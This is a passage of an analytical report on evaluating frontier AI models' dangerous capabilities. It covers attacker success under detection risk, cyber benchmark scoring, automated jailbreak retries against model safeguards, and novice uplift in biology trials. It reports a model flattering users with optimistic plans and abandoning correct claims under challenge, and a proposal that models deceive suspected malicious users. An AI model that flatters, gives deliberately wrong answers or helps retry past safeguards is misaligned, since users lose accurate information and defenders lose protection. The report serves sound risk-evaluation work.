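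Better judging also did little to improve answer selection. Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500, by 1.4 on a set of olympiad problems, and not at all on a third benchmark. On AIME 2025, it raised the number of problems solved from one to two. Chen and colleagues tested only small models and only mathematics, so their results are weak evidence about whether a frontier model could learn to judge a laboratory plan.

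### Whether the gains carry over to tasks nobody can check

If training a model on checkable tasks made it better at everything, it would also help novices who bring it tasks that can't be checked. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward.

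| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer key | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 79.4% |

The evidence is mixed on whether practice on problems with checkable answers helps with other tasks. Practice on mathematics problems that contained almost no programming raised the programming score by 24 points and more than doubled the score on open-ended requests. But a similar model trained with an answer key on 46 times as many prompts reached only 65.0% on open-ended requests, so more checkable practice did not seem to help further. Using a reward model to train on conversation worked much better.

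A higher open-ended score may reflect clearer or more helpful writing rather than more accurate content, because another language model judged which of two replies was better. The starting model had little training in following instructions, so it had plenty of room to improve in this way. On graduate-level science, where knowledge matters more, neither model trained with an answer key improved, but that test has few questions and could have missed a gain of a few points.

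Two of the earlier studies also found limits. After Zhai and colleagues' search training, the model still solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems, the same number as before. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models could handle harder versions of the problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

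The evidence suggests that training carries over somewhat to related skills and to the general quality of answers. It gives much less reason to expect a model to gain specialist knowledge or new methods in a field it did not practice. An evaluator can test this by training a model on tasks that an attacker could check, then having experts grade its first attempts at tasks the attacker could not check.

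### Using pass@k to forecast later models

If training turns rare successes into common ones, a model's pass@k before training should help predict its pass@1 afterward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) applies this within a single project, using pass@k at large k to predict which version of a model will have the highest pass@1 after RL.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to future models in its October 2025 study of FrontierMath. It reasoned that further training to make models reliable on the 57% of problems that at least one of them had already solved would bring them most of the way to the 70% that Epoch had projected for the first half of 2026.

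Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, has a longer record of results. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Score | Repeated runs | Solved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, late 2025 | 13% | 17% (2 runs) | about 19% |
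| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 31% | | |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | 38% (Pro version) | 38% (10 runs, standard version) | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | | |

By late 2025, models had together solved about 19% of these problems, and within months GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. It solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before, so the improvement was not only in reliability. The next pooled figure, 42%, underestimated later scores by even more, since GPT-6 Astra reached 98% the same year.

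Part of that last jump came from changes to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Models had solved 20 before the update. Even if all 12 corrected problems had been impossible before and models had then solved every one, the score would still have been below 80%.

On this benchmark, later models solved a larger share of problems on the first attempt than earlier models had solved at least once in repeated attempts. The earlier results could not be used to predict when this would happen. Mathematics is a favourable case, because developers can check answers automatically and train on them. In a field without such a check, a high pass@k is weaker evidence that later models will succeed on the first attempt, since developers may have no way to reward the rare successes.

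## Cyberattacks: success is often visible, but failed attempts have a price

In hacking, as in mathematics, a program can often check immediately whether an attempt worked, and attackers can usually run the same check as evaluators. Attackers' results can therefore come close to the best-of-n score. But a failed attack on a live system can alert the defender, so an attacker may not get all n attempts used to calculate the score.

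### The hidden flag as a check

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a string of text, called the flag, in a program or computer with a security weakness. The string is too long to guess, so anyone who submits it has almost certainly broken in, and the check rarely rejects a correct attempt.

Human hackers compete on the same challenges, so they are easy to compare with models. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions. In one of the hardest competitions that year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

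Real targets contain no flags, but an attacker gets similar evidence of success when they read a protected file or run their own program on the target. If one of a hundred attempts succeeds, they will know which one. For tasks like this, pass@k is a fair estimate of what someone with k attempts could achieve, as long as failed attempts have no consequences beyond the time and computing they use.

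A model can also obtain a flag by a route the evaluator did not intend. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws, therefore also requires an AI judge to confirm, after the model retrieves the flag, that it exploited the intended flaw. In the tests of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports, the judge was also Opus 5, so the weaknesses of self-judgement apply.

The second check makes sense for comparing models' skills, but an attacker doesn't care which flaw let them in. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, an evaluator should also count flags the model obtained through other real flaws, and exclude only shortcuts created by the test set-up.

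Many flag challenges are now too easy to be useful tests. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 challenges from four competitions, and Anthropic runs 35 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 89%, and its successor Opus 4.6 solved every challenge on all 30 attempts, which leaves no verifier gap to measure.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the most harm a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Before its release, the researchers trained the model further in biology (covered in the next section) and hacking, assuming an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars.

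For hacking, they used reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave the model a command line and a web browser. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so they had another model list the websites with solutions and blocked those sites. They kept the hardest challenges, from professional competitions, for the final test. They scored the model by pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds.

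The training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below OpenAI's o3. On five simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, no model succeeded without hints, so even a perfect check for success would not have helped an attacker there. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or mishandling slow commands.

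In another setup, the model proposed k possible next actions at each step and selected one as the best. This raised the score by no more than four percentage points. The model had the target's responses to its earlier actions, but the flag confirms only a finished attack, so there was no feedback on which of the proposed actions was best.

To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

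pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^(k^α)

With α = 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means each new attempt adds less, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. With α = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts.

They call this a naive estimate. Like the fitted curves described earlier, it doesn't account for challenges the model can never solve, so the true number of attempts could be much higher.

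Wallace and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced attacker could make 367 attempts offline, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. If each attempt had a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of making all 367 unnoticed would be 2.5%.

The scores are out of date. In 2025, OpenAI rated all its models well below "High" in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High. But the difference between offline and live attempts matters just as much for the newer models.

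### When a failed attempt can end the operation

Suppose each attempt on a live system has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the operation, because the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- it succeeds (2%)
- it fails and ends the operation (98% × 5%, or 4.9%)
- it fails and the attacker can try again (93.1%)

The third outcome only postpones the result. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore the first probability divided by the sum of the first two, 0.02 / 0.069, or about 29%. In general, if p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance that a failure ends the operation,

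chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 - p)d)

| Attempts planned | If failures are free | If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 28.2% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 29.0% |

The operation lasts 14.5 attempts on average, so planning more than about 50 adds almost nothing. The attacker can still check each attempt perfectly and immediately, but falls short of the oracle score because they run out of attempts.

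The next table gives the chance of eventual success for other values of p and d.

| Success per attempt | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 95.3% | 67.1% | 29.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96.2% | 83.3% | 55.6% |

When p and d are small and equal, the attacker has about an even chance of success. A best-of-n score with a large n can hide the improvement that matters most here. If a new model raises p from 2% to 20%, the oracle score at 200 attempts rises by less than two points, but the attacker's chance of success at d = 5% rises from 29% to 83%. For live attacks, evaluators should therefore report pass@1 and a range of values for d.

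The formula assumes that p and d stay constant. In practice, defenders may become more alert after each failed attempt or repair the weakness, and either would lower the attacker's chances. An attacker can also learn from a failure, which would raise the chances of success.

The chance of success also depends on how many targets the attacker would accept. If an attack on one particular organisation has a 29% chance of success, an attacker who would accept any of ten similar organisations has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one, provided the organisations don't warn each other.

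An attacker who can obtain a copy of the target's software can also make most of the attempts offline. If an attack developed that way works on the live system 60% of the time, the chance of eventual success is 97% even with d = 5%. How well offline success carries over depends on how closely the copy matches the target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Astra spent 29 hours developing a working attack on a web browser. Experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release.

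### Scoring rules in the 2026 system cards

Developers now publish many cybersecurity scores with each major model, but the rules for counting attempts differ between tests and sometimes within the same benchmark. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each flaw has 16 flags, which mark stages from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

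OpenAI makes five attempts per flaw. If any attempt reaches the final stage, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, the score is the number of different flags the five attempts captured together. This total can exceed even the oracle best-of-five score. If one attempt captures flags 1 to 6 and another captures flags 1 to 4 and 7 to 8, the model gets credit for eight flags, although no single attempt captured more than six.

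Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. On a newer set of flaws, made public after Astra's training cutoff, OpenAI reports a score of 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic pools three attempts per flaw instead of five, so its pooled score of 70% for Claude Opus 5 is not directly comparable with Astra's 100%. Anthropic also counts single runs that reached the final stage, which Opus 5 did in 99 of 410 runs, or 24%. The 24% is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs a complete attack on the first try, because the 70% includes partial progress and the benefit of retries. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 222 complete attacks in 410 runs, or 54%.

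| Test and model | Single attempt, on average | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | |
| Firefox 147, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% (any of 4) |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% (any of 4) |
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 scenarios at least once |
| CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 scenarios at least once |

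In the Firefox test, a model has to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into a working attack that copies a secret file. The test leaves out the browser's outer layer of protection. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs, so retries would barely raise its score.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The evaluator accepts a solution only if it meets six objectives. An attacker can test some of their conclusions by running the program but doesn't have the evaluator's checks. With four attempts, they could therefore probably achieve a score between Astra's 88.0% and its 99.2%.

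CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, and consists of long attacks with many linked steps. Its scenarios include defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the average success rate and the number of scenarios solved at least once, and other testers could usefully report both. The average success rate, 59%, is the better guide for an attacker who gets only one try.

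Irregular also tested Astra on 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. On a separate set of shorter tasks, the success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion. Evasion is probably the category most relevant to d, so the newer model may have improved an attacker's chance of success per attempt much more than their chance of staying unnoticed.

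Successful runs have also become cheaper. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's at the same price per token. The same budget now buys more successes offline, where failures cost only money.

### Government tests without active defenders

AISI, the British government's testing institute, tests models on simulated networks where the attacker already has a foothold. Anthropic reports AISI's finding that Opus 5 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

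AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so that many tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000 before any discounts. If a model at those prices succeeded 80% of the time, each success would cost $1,000 to $5,000 on average.

No model has completed the attack on a second network, which has some basic defences. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, while the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. But Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than either. The ranking therefore depends on whether we compare best attempts or averages, and averages should matter more to an attacker who risks detection.

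On a third network, which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model has succeeded. If one success were enough to count a network as solved, this result would look the same as the 8 out of 10 above.

None of the three networks has active defenders. The software records detections, but nobody acts on them, so d is effectively zero. AISI lists the lack of defenders as a limitation, along with the small size of the networks and the starting access it gives the model.

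Evaluators could use the recorded detections to estimate the effect of a defence. Counting a run as a failure if a detection came before the final step gives the score for an attacker whom the first alert would stop. Real defenders miss some alerts, so against them the same runs would score somewhere between this estimate and the original score. Evaluators should also tell the model that a detection ends the run, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid detection.

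### Retrying against the model's safeguards

The developers' scores above are mostly for models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, so Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.8.

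An attacker with only public access must first get past these safeguards, and here too they can retry and see whether they succeeded. OpenAI therefore tests resistance over n attacks, and its model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Opus 5's safeguards, with 150 attempts at each task, and Anthropic reports that the attacker completed none of the tasks. This is good evidence that the safeguards hold against an attacker with a similar method and budget. For any one task, though, 150 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt, and at that rate someone able to make several hundred attempts could still get through. The developer can make this harder by closing accounts after repeated violations, which is another way to raise d.

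### Confirming the flaws that a model reports

Searching source code for flaws is mostly offline work, so retries are easy and nobody notices the failures. But a reported flaw isn't proof of success, as a flag is in a capture-the-flag exercise, so somebody has to check whether the flaw is real.

For some kinds of flaw, the model can supply an input that crashes the program. Anyone can check the crash by running the program on that input, which filters out many mistaken reports, but most crashes are far from a usable attack. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives a model about 830 starting points in open-source software and grades the model's findings, from a simple crash to taking control of the program.

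| Model | Found at least a crash | Took control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took control of four times as many targets as Opus 5 did. That was still only about 2% of the targets. Counting crashes would greatly overstate what an attacker could use and hide the difference between the models.

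A working demonstration can also point to the wrong flaw. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find 183 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in browsers. OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably trace a demonstration to its cause, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI added a second AI agent that examined each attempt and tested whether repairing the supposed cause made the demonstration fail. A maintainer who receives a report has to check the cause in a similar way.

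Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the test conditions. Irregular reports that Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript software and used it to run its own code. One of the browser's layers of protection was switched off for the test, so under ordinary settings an attacker would need a second flaw. By contrast, Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that Irregular reproduced in several versions, including the latest.

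Public totals usually count only the vulnerabilities found. Models in Anthropic's Mythos family helped uncover 271 in Firefox, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). To work out how often a model's reports are right, an evaluator also needs to know how many reports the model made and how many the maintainers confirmed, rejected as wrong or already had.

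Repairs should be counted separately, because a confirmed flaw may go unfixed for a long time. Some repairs come quickly. Anthropic's Firefox test used crashes from flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in version 147, and version 148 fixed those flaws. But OpenAI was still reporting two new flaws to maintainers when it published Astra's card. Flaws like these should count as pending, not as confirmed or rejected.

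Suppose a model makes 200 reports, of which 10 are right, and an expert needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 800 hours, or 80 hours per real flaw. If requiring a demonstration with each report removes 90% of the wrong reports and two of the right ones, 27 reports remain. Checking those takes 108 hours, or 13.5 hours per real flaw.

The maintainers have to read all 27 reports to find the eight real flaws and then repair each one, but an attacker can stop at the first usable flaw. If all eight are usable, an attacker as skilled as the maintainers needs about 12 hours on average to find one. If only one is usable, the average is about 56 hours. The same reports can therefore quickly help an attacker while overwhelming the people who have to fix the software.

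## Biological and chemical weapons: success is hard to check

A hacker who reads a protected file knows that the attack has worked. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological or chemical weapon gets a written plan, and nothing in the text confirms that it would work. A model can write a hundred such plans in an hour. To find a sound one, the person has to either recognise it by reading, which takes expertise, or test the plans in a laboratory, which is slow and also takes skill.

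### Why a failed experiment teaches a novice so little

Living material takes time to grow, so a mistake on the first day may not show until the second week. Each test uses up supplies. Seeking feedback is also risky, because dangerous material can injure the person handling it, and buying supplies or asking a specialist for advice can attract attention. Even a product that passes every laboratory test can fail as a weapon.

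Evaluators also have trouble checking this kind of work. Anthropic reports that the automatic grader for one of its biology tests may pass designs that would not work and exclude approaches that might work.

The result of a test can also be ambiguous. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being right. A wrong plan never works, and a right one works only if the person carries it out properly, which an expert manages 80% of the time and a novice 20%. After one failure, the expert should lower their estimate of that chance to 17%, but the novice should lower theirs only to 44%, because a novice would probably have failed even with a right plan. The expert's estimate falls below 1% after three failures, and the novice's after 21. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so a novice who makes the same handling mistake every time learns even less.

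Much of the difference between the two people is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Examples are keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Tacit knowledge helps people check the work as well as do it. Someone who has done similar work may notice that a plan leaves out a necessary step, see early that an experiment is going wrong, or tell a handling mistake from a mistake in the plan.

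### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with real laboratory work. (This trial is separate from Hong, Burnham and Bye's tests of Epoch AI's own work.) There were few earlier hands-on studies, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues) describes one of them, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A very small trial can show whether a method is practical, but it can't measure a modest effect. With five people in each group, three successes in one group and none in the other could easily be luck, because three successes would all fall in that group 8% of the time by chance.

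Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models.

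The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the skills needed to build a virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but left them to find their own methods and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Staff measured the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and participants who assembled DNA received its full sequence within a day. Both groups therefore had a free and reliable check on finished work, which a novice working in secret would probably lack.

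The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 finished all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The results for individual tasks come from the paper and from a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Median attempts to succeed (internet only, with models) |
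|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 8, 5 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 4, 3 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 2, 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 2, 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2, 2 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

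The group with models showed signs of modest gains on intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. In Active Site's summary, which uses a different count of steps, the figure is 16 out of 17. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

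The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6, so the data fit anything from a somewhat lower success rate to more than double the rate.

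Individual ability seems to have mattered more than access to models. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% to 3% of each group would have done both. More than 5% of each group finished all three core tasks, so the same few people tended to succeed at all three.

The number of attempts matters for interpreting best-of-n scores. People who completed the three hardest tasks typically succeeded on their second try. A model can write a hundred answers to such a task, but a novice could have tested at most a few of them in eight weeks.

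### Faster requests, but no more correct ones

The clearest evidence about recognising errors comes from the DNA task, in which participants had to work out which pieces and supplies they needed. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with access to models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

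The researchers had expected growing cells, by contrast, to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and models seemed to help more than on any other core task. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it. Novices therefore don't always fail for lack of tacit knowledge. On the DNA task, an undetected error in the written design could be enough to stop them.

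Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. They did not test this directly, and their data also fit another explanation, that participants did not make full use of the models: 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. But people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

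Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without came to think models would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

These results cover only novices who work alone with a laboratory and supplies already in place, not teams, trained scientists or someone who must first obtain equipment in secret. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

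### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models helped much more when the work was entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biological risk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the shorter questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models.

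According to the paper, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, without models or help from colleagues, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The result therefore shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can beat an expert with little time and no model, but not how the novice compares with an expert who also has a model.

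Novices with models often did worse than the models on their own:

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% | |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | |

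In the first two rows, a novice who had copied the model's answer without reading it would have scored far higher than the novices did. The novices could question several models as often as they liked, so they had more than one answer to choose from. An oracle choosing among those answers would probably have scored higher than one model alone. The novices scored much lower, so they seem to have lost correct answers through their choices.

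Novices may also have fallen short because they used a weaker model or asked worse questions, and nobody can know in advance which model will do best without an answer key. The paper does not report how often novices passed over a correct answer that appeared in their conversations. The comparison therefore shows that novices did not get the full value of the models, but not how much of the loss came from failing to recognise good answers.

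Other results suggest that difficulty recognising correct answers was part of the problem. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Yet those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When participants said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% with models and about 35% without. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them very overconfident.

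Comparing models' answers can expose an error without showing which answer is right. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a troubleshooting question and had to look for outside evidence to settle it. This check works only if such evidence exists and the person can understand it.

In an apparent exception, novices with models beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam. This is weak evidence that novices add something of their own, because the sample had only 18 questions and the researchers stopped collecting data early after a few participants found the questions posted online.

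Zhang and colleagues' findings apply to novices answering a well-defined question. The study did not test whether those novices could carry out the answer in a laboratory.

### Why the two trials differ

The models were of the same generation, so their age doesn't explain the difference. Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4 became available partway through the computer-based study.

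The tasks were very different. Experts had written most of the questions in the computer-based study, so they had already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. Many of the questions also listed the possible answers. In the laboratory, participants first had to notice that something was wrong and work out how to describe it. After finding a correct answer, they still had to do the work by hand.

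Long tasks also make small gains hard to detect. Suppose a task has five steps and models raise the success rate on each from 50% to 55%. The chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 5.0%. That is a large relative gain, but only about two extra successes per hundred people. A trial with about 76 people in each group would almost certainly miss it.

The resources people had without a model also mattered. The internet group in the laboratory could watch demonstrations of many techniques, which may have replaced much of what a model could offer. In one long written exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key scientific paper. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models may help people more with finding information than with using it correctly once they have it.

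Both trials are now well over a year old. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 58% on an updated version of the virology troubleshooting test, about twice what novices scored with the 2025 models. There is less evidence on what people achieve with newer models. *Section 2*, an unofficial rendering of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists a virology trial in which participants with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. If those figures are right, newer models still leave several serious faults for the user to catch, though fewer than before.

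It is hard to run new laboratory trials fast enough to keep up with model releases. In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors writes that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies released four new frontier models. The author also asks how researchers can search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. If specialists with the full records find that difficult, a novice in the middle of an experiment probably will too.

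### Majority voting on biology questions

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further to maximise its biological capabilities, then tested majority voting on it. Voting over more answers did not improve its score on either a test of tacit knowledge or a test of troubleshooting.

On questions like these, a user with no other check therefore gains nothing from the extra attempts. We can't work out how large the verifier gap was, because the result doesn't include how often at least one answer was right. Someone who could recognise the right answer might still have benefited.

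The same experiments suggest that the model would have been a poor judge of laboratory plans. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because early tests had shown that this was its weakest skill compared with experts. Even after the training, it did not match the experts at this task, though it surpassed them on a set of long written questions. A model can therefore write convincing answers about biology and still be worse than an expert at finding errors in a procedure.

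The good scores on tacit knowledge also need careful interpretation. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on that test, which consists of written questions about things laboratory workers usually learn by experience. A user who reads a correct answer about a technique still has to learn to perform it and to notice when it is going wrong.

These results apply to the same skilled, well-funded attacker as the hacking tests. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A novice could use such a model if somebody else trained and shared it, but would still need a way to check its answers. The voting result comes from one 2025 model and two tests, so evaluators should retest it on any newer model.

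### Who catches the model's errors

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes red-teaming exercises, in which experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks with the model to find out what a malicious user could achieve. Participants mostly used an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals.

The model tended to propose optimistic plans and to assure users that real obstacles would not be a problem. It readily revised a plan when a user challenged it. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

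This is the most direct evidence that the value of a model's plan depends on the user's ability to check it. But it comes from reviewers' feedback, and Anthropic doesn't report how many errors there were or how often they were caught. The errors may also have been more common in the version without refusals than in the released model.

A moderate difference in the ability to catch errors can matter a great deal in a long plan. Suppose a plan contains four serious faults and fails unless the user catches all of them. A user who catches each fault 90% of the time will catch all four 66% of the time, while one who catches each fault 40% of the time will catch all four less than 3% of the time.

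A novice could challenge every claim without knowing which ones are wrong. Because the model readily revises its claims when challenged, this might correct some real errors. But if the model also revises claims that were correct, the novice may replace a sound step with a bad one and have no way to tell.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit this weakness by giving malicious users plausible but wrong answers. They argue that such an answer may hinder a malicious user more than a refusal, which is obvious and prompts the user to look elsewhere. The approach would do little against an expert who can spot the error, and it could mislead an honest researcher whose question looked suspicious.

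Anthropic also asked some of its STEM Fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to attempt a design. The model contributed substantially to the designs, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. The fellows said the model gave arguments against weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones. They also said they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions, so their experience may not apply to people without it.

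An evaluator could directly measure how novices and experts differ in judging plans. They would collect model-written plans for harmless laboratory tasks, have specialists establish which ones work, and ask novices and experts to accept or reject each plan without being told which ones work. Some novices should also have a model to help them review the plans. About 100 independent judgements of faulty plans per group would be enough to estimate how often that group accepts them, to within ten percentage points. Using the same plans, the evaluator could then count how many faults each group corrects after questioning the model.

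### Experts and states have better checks

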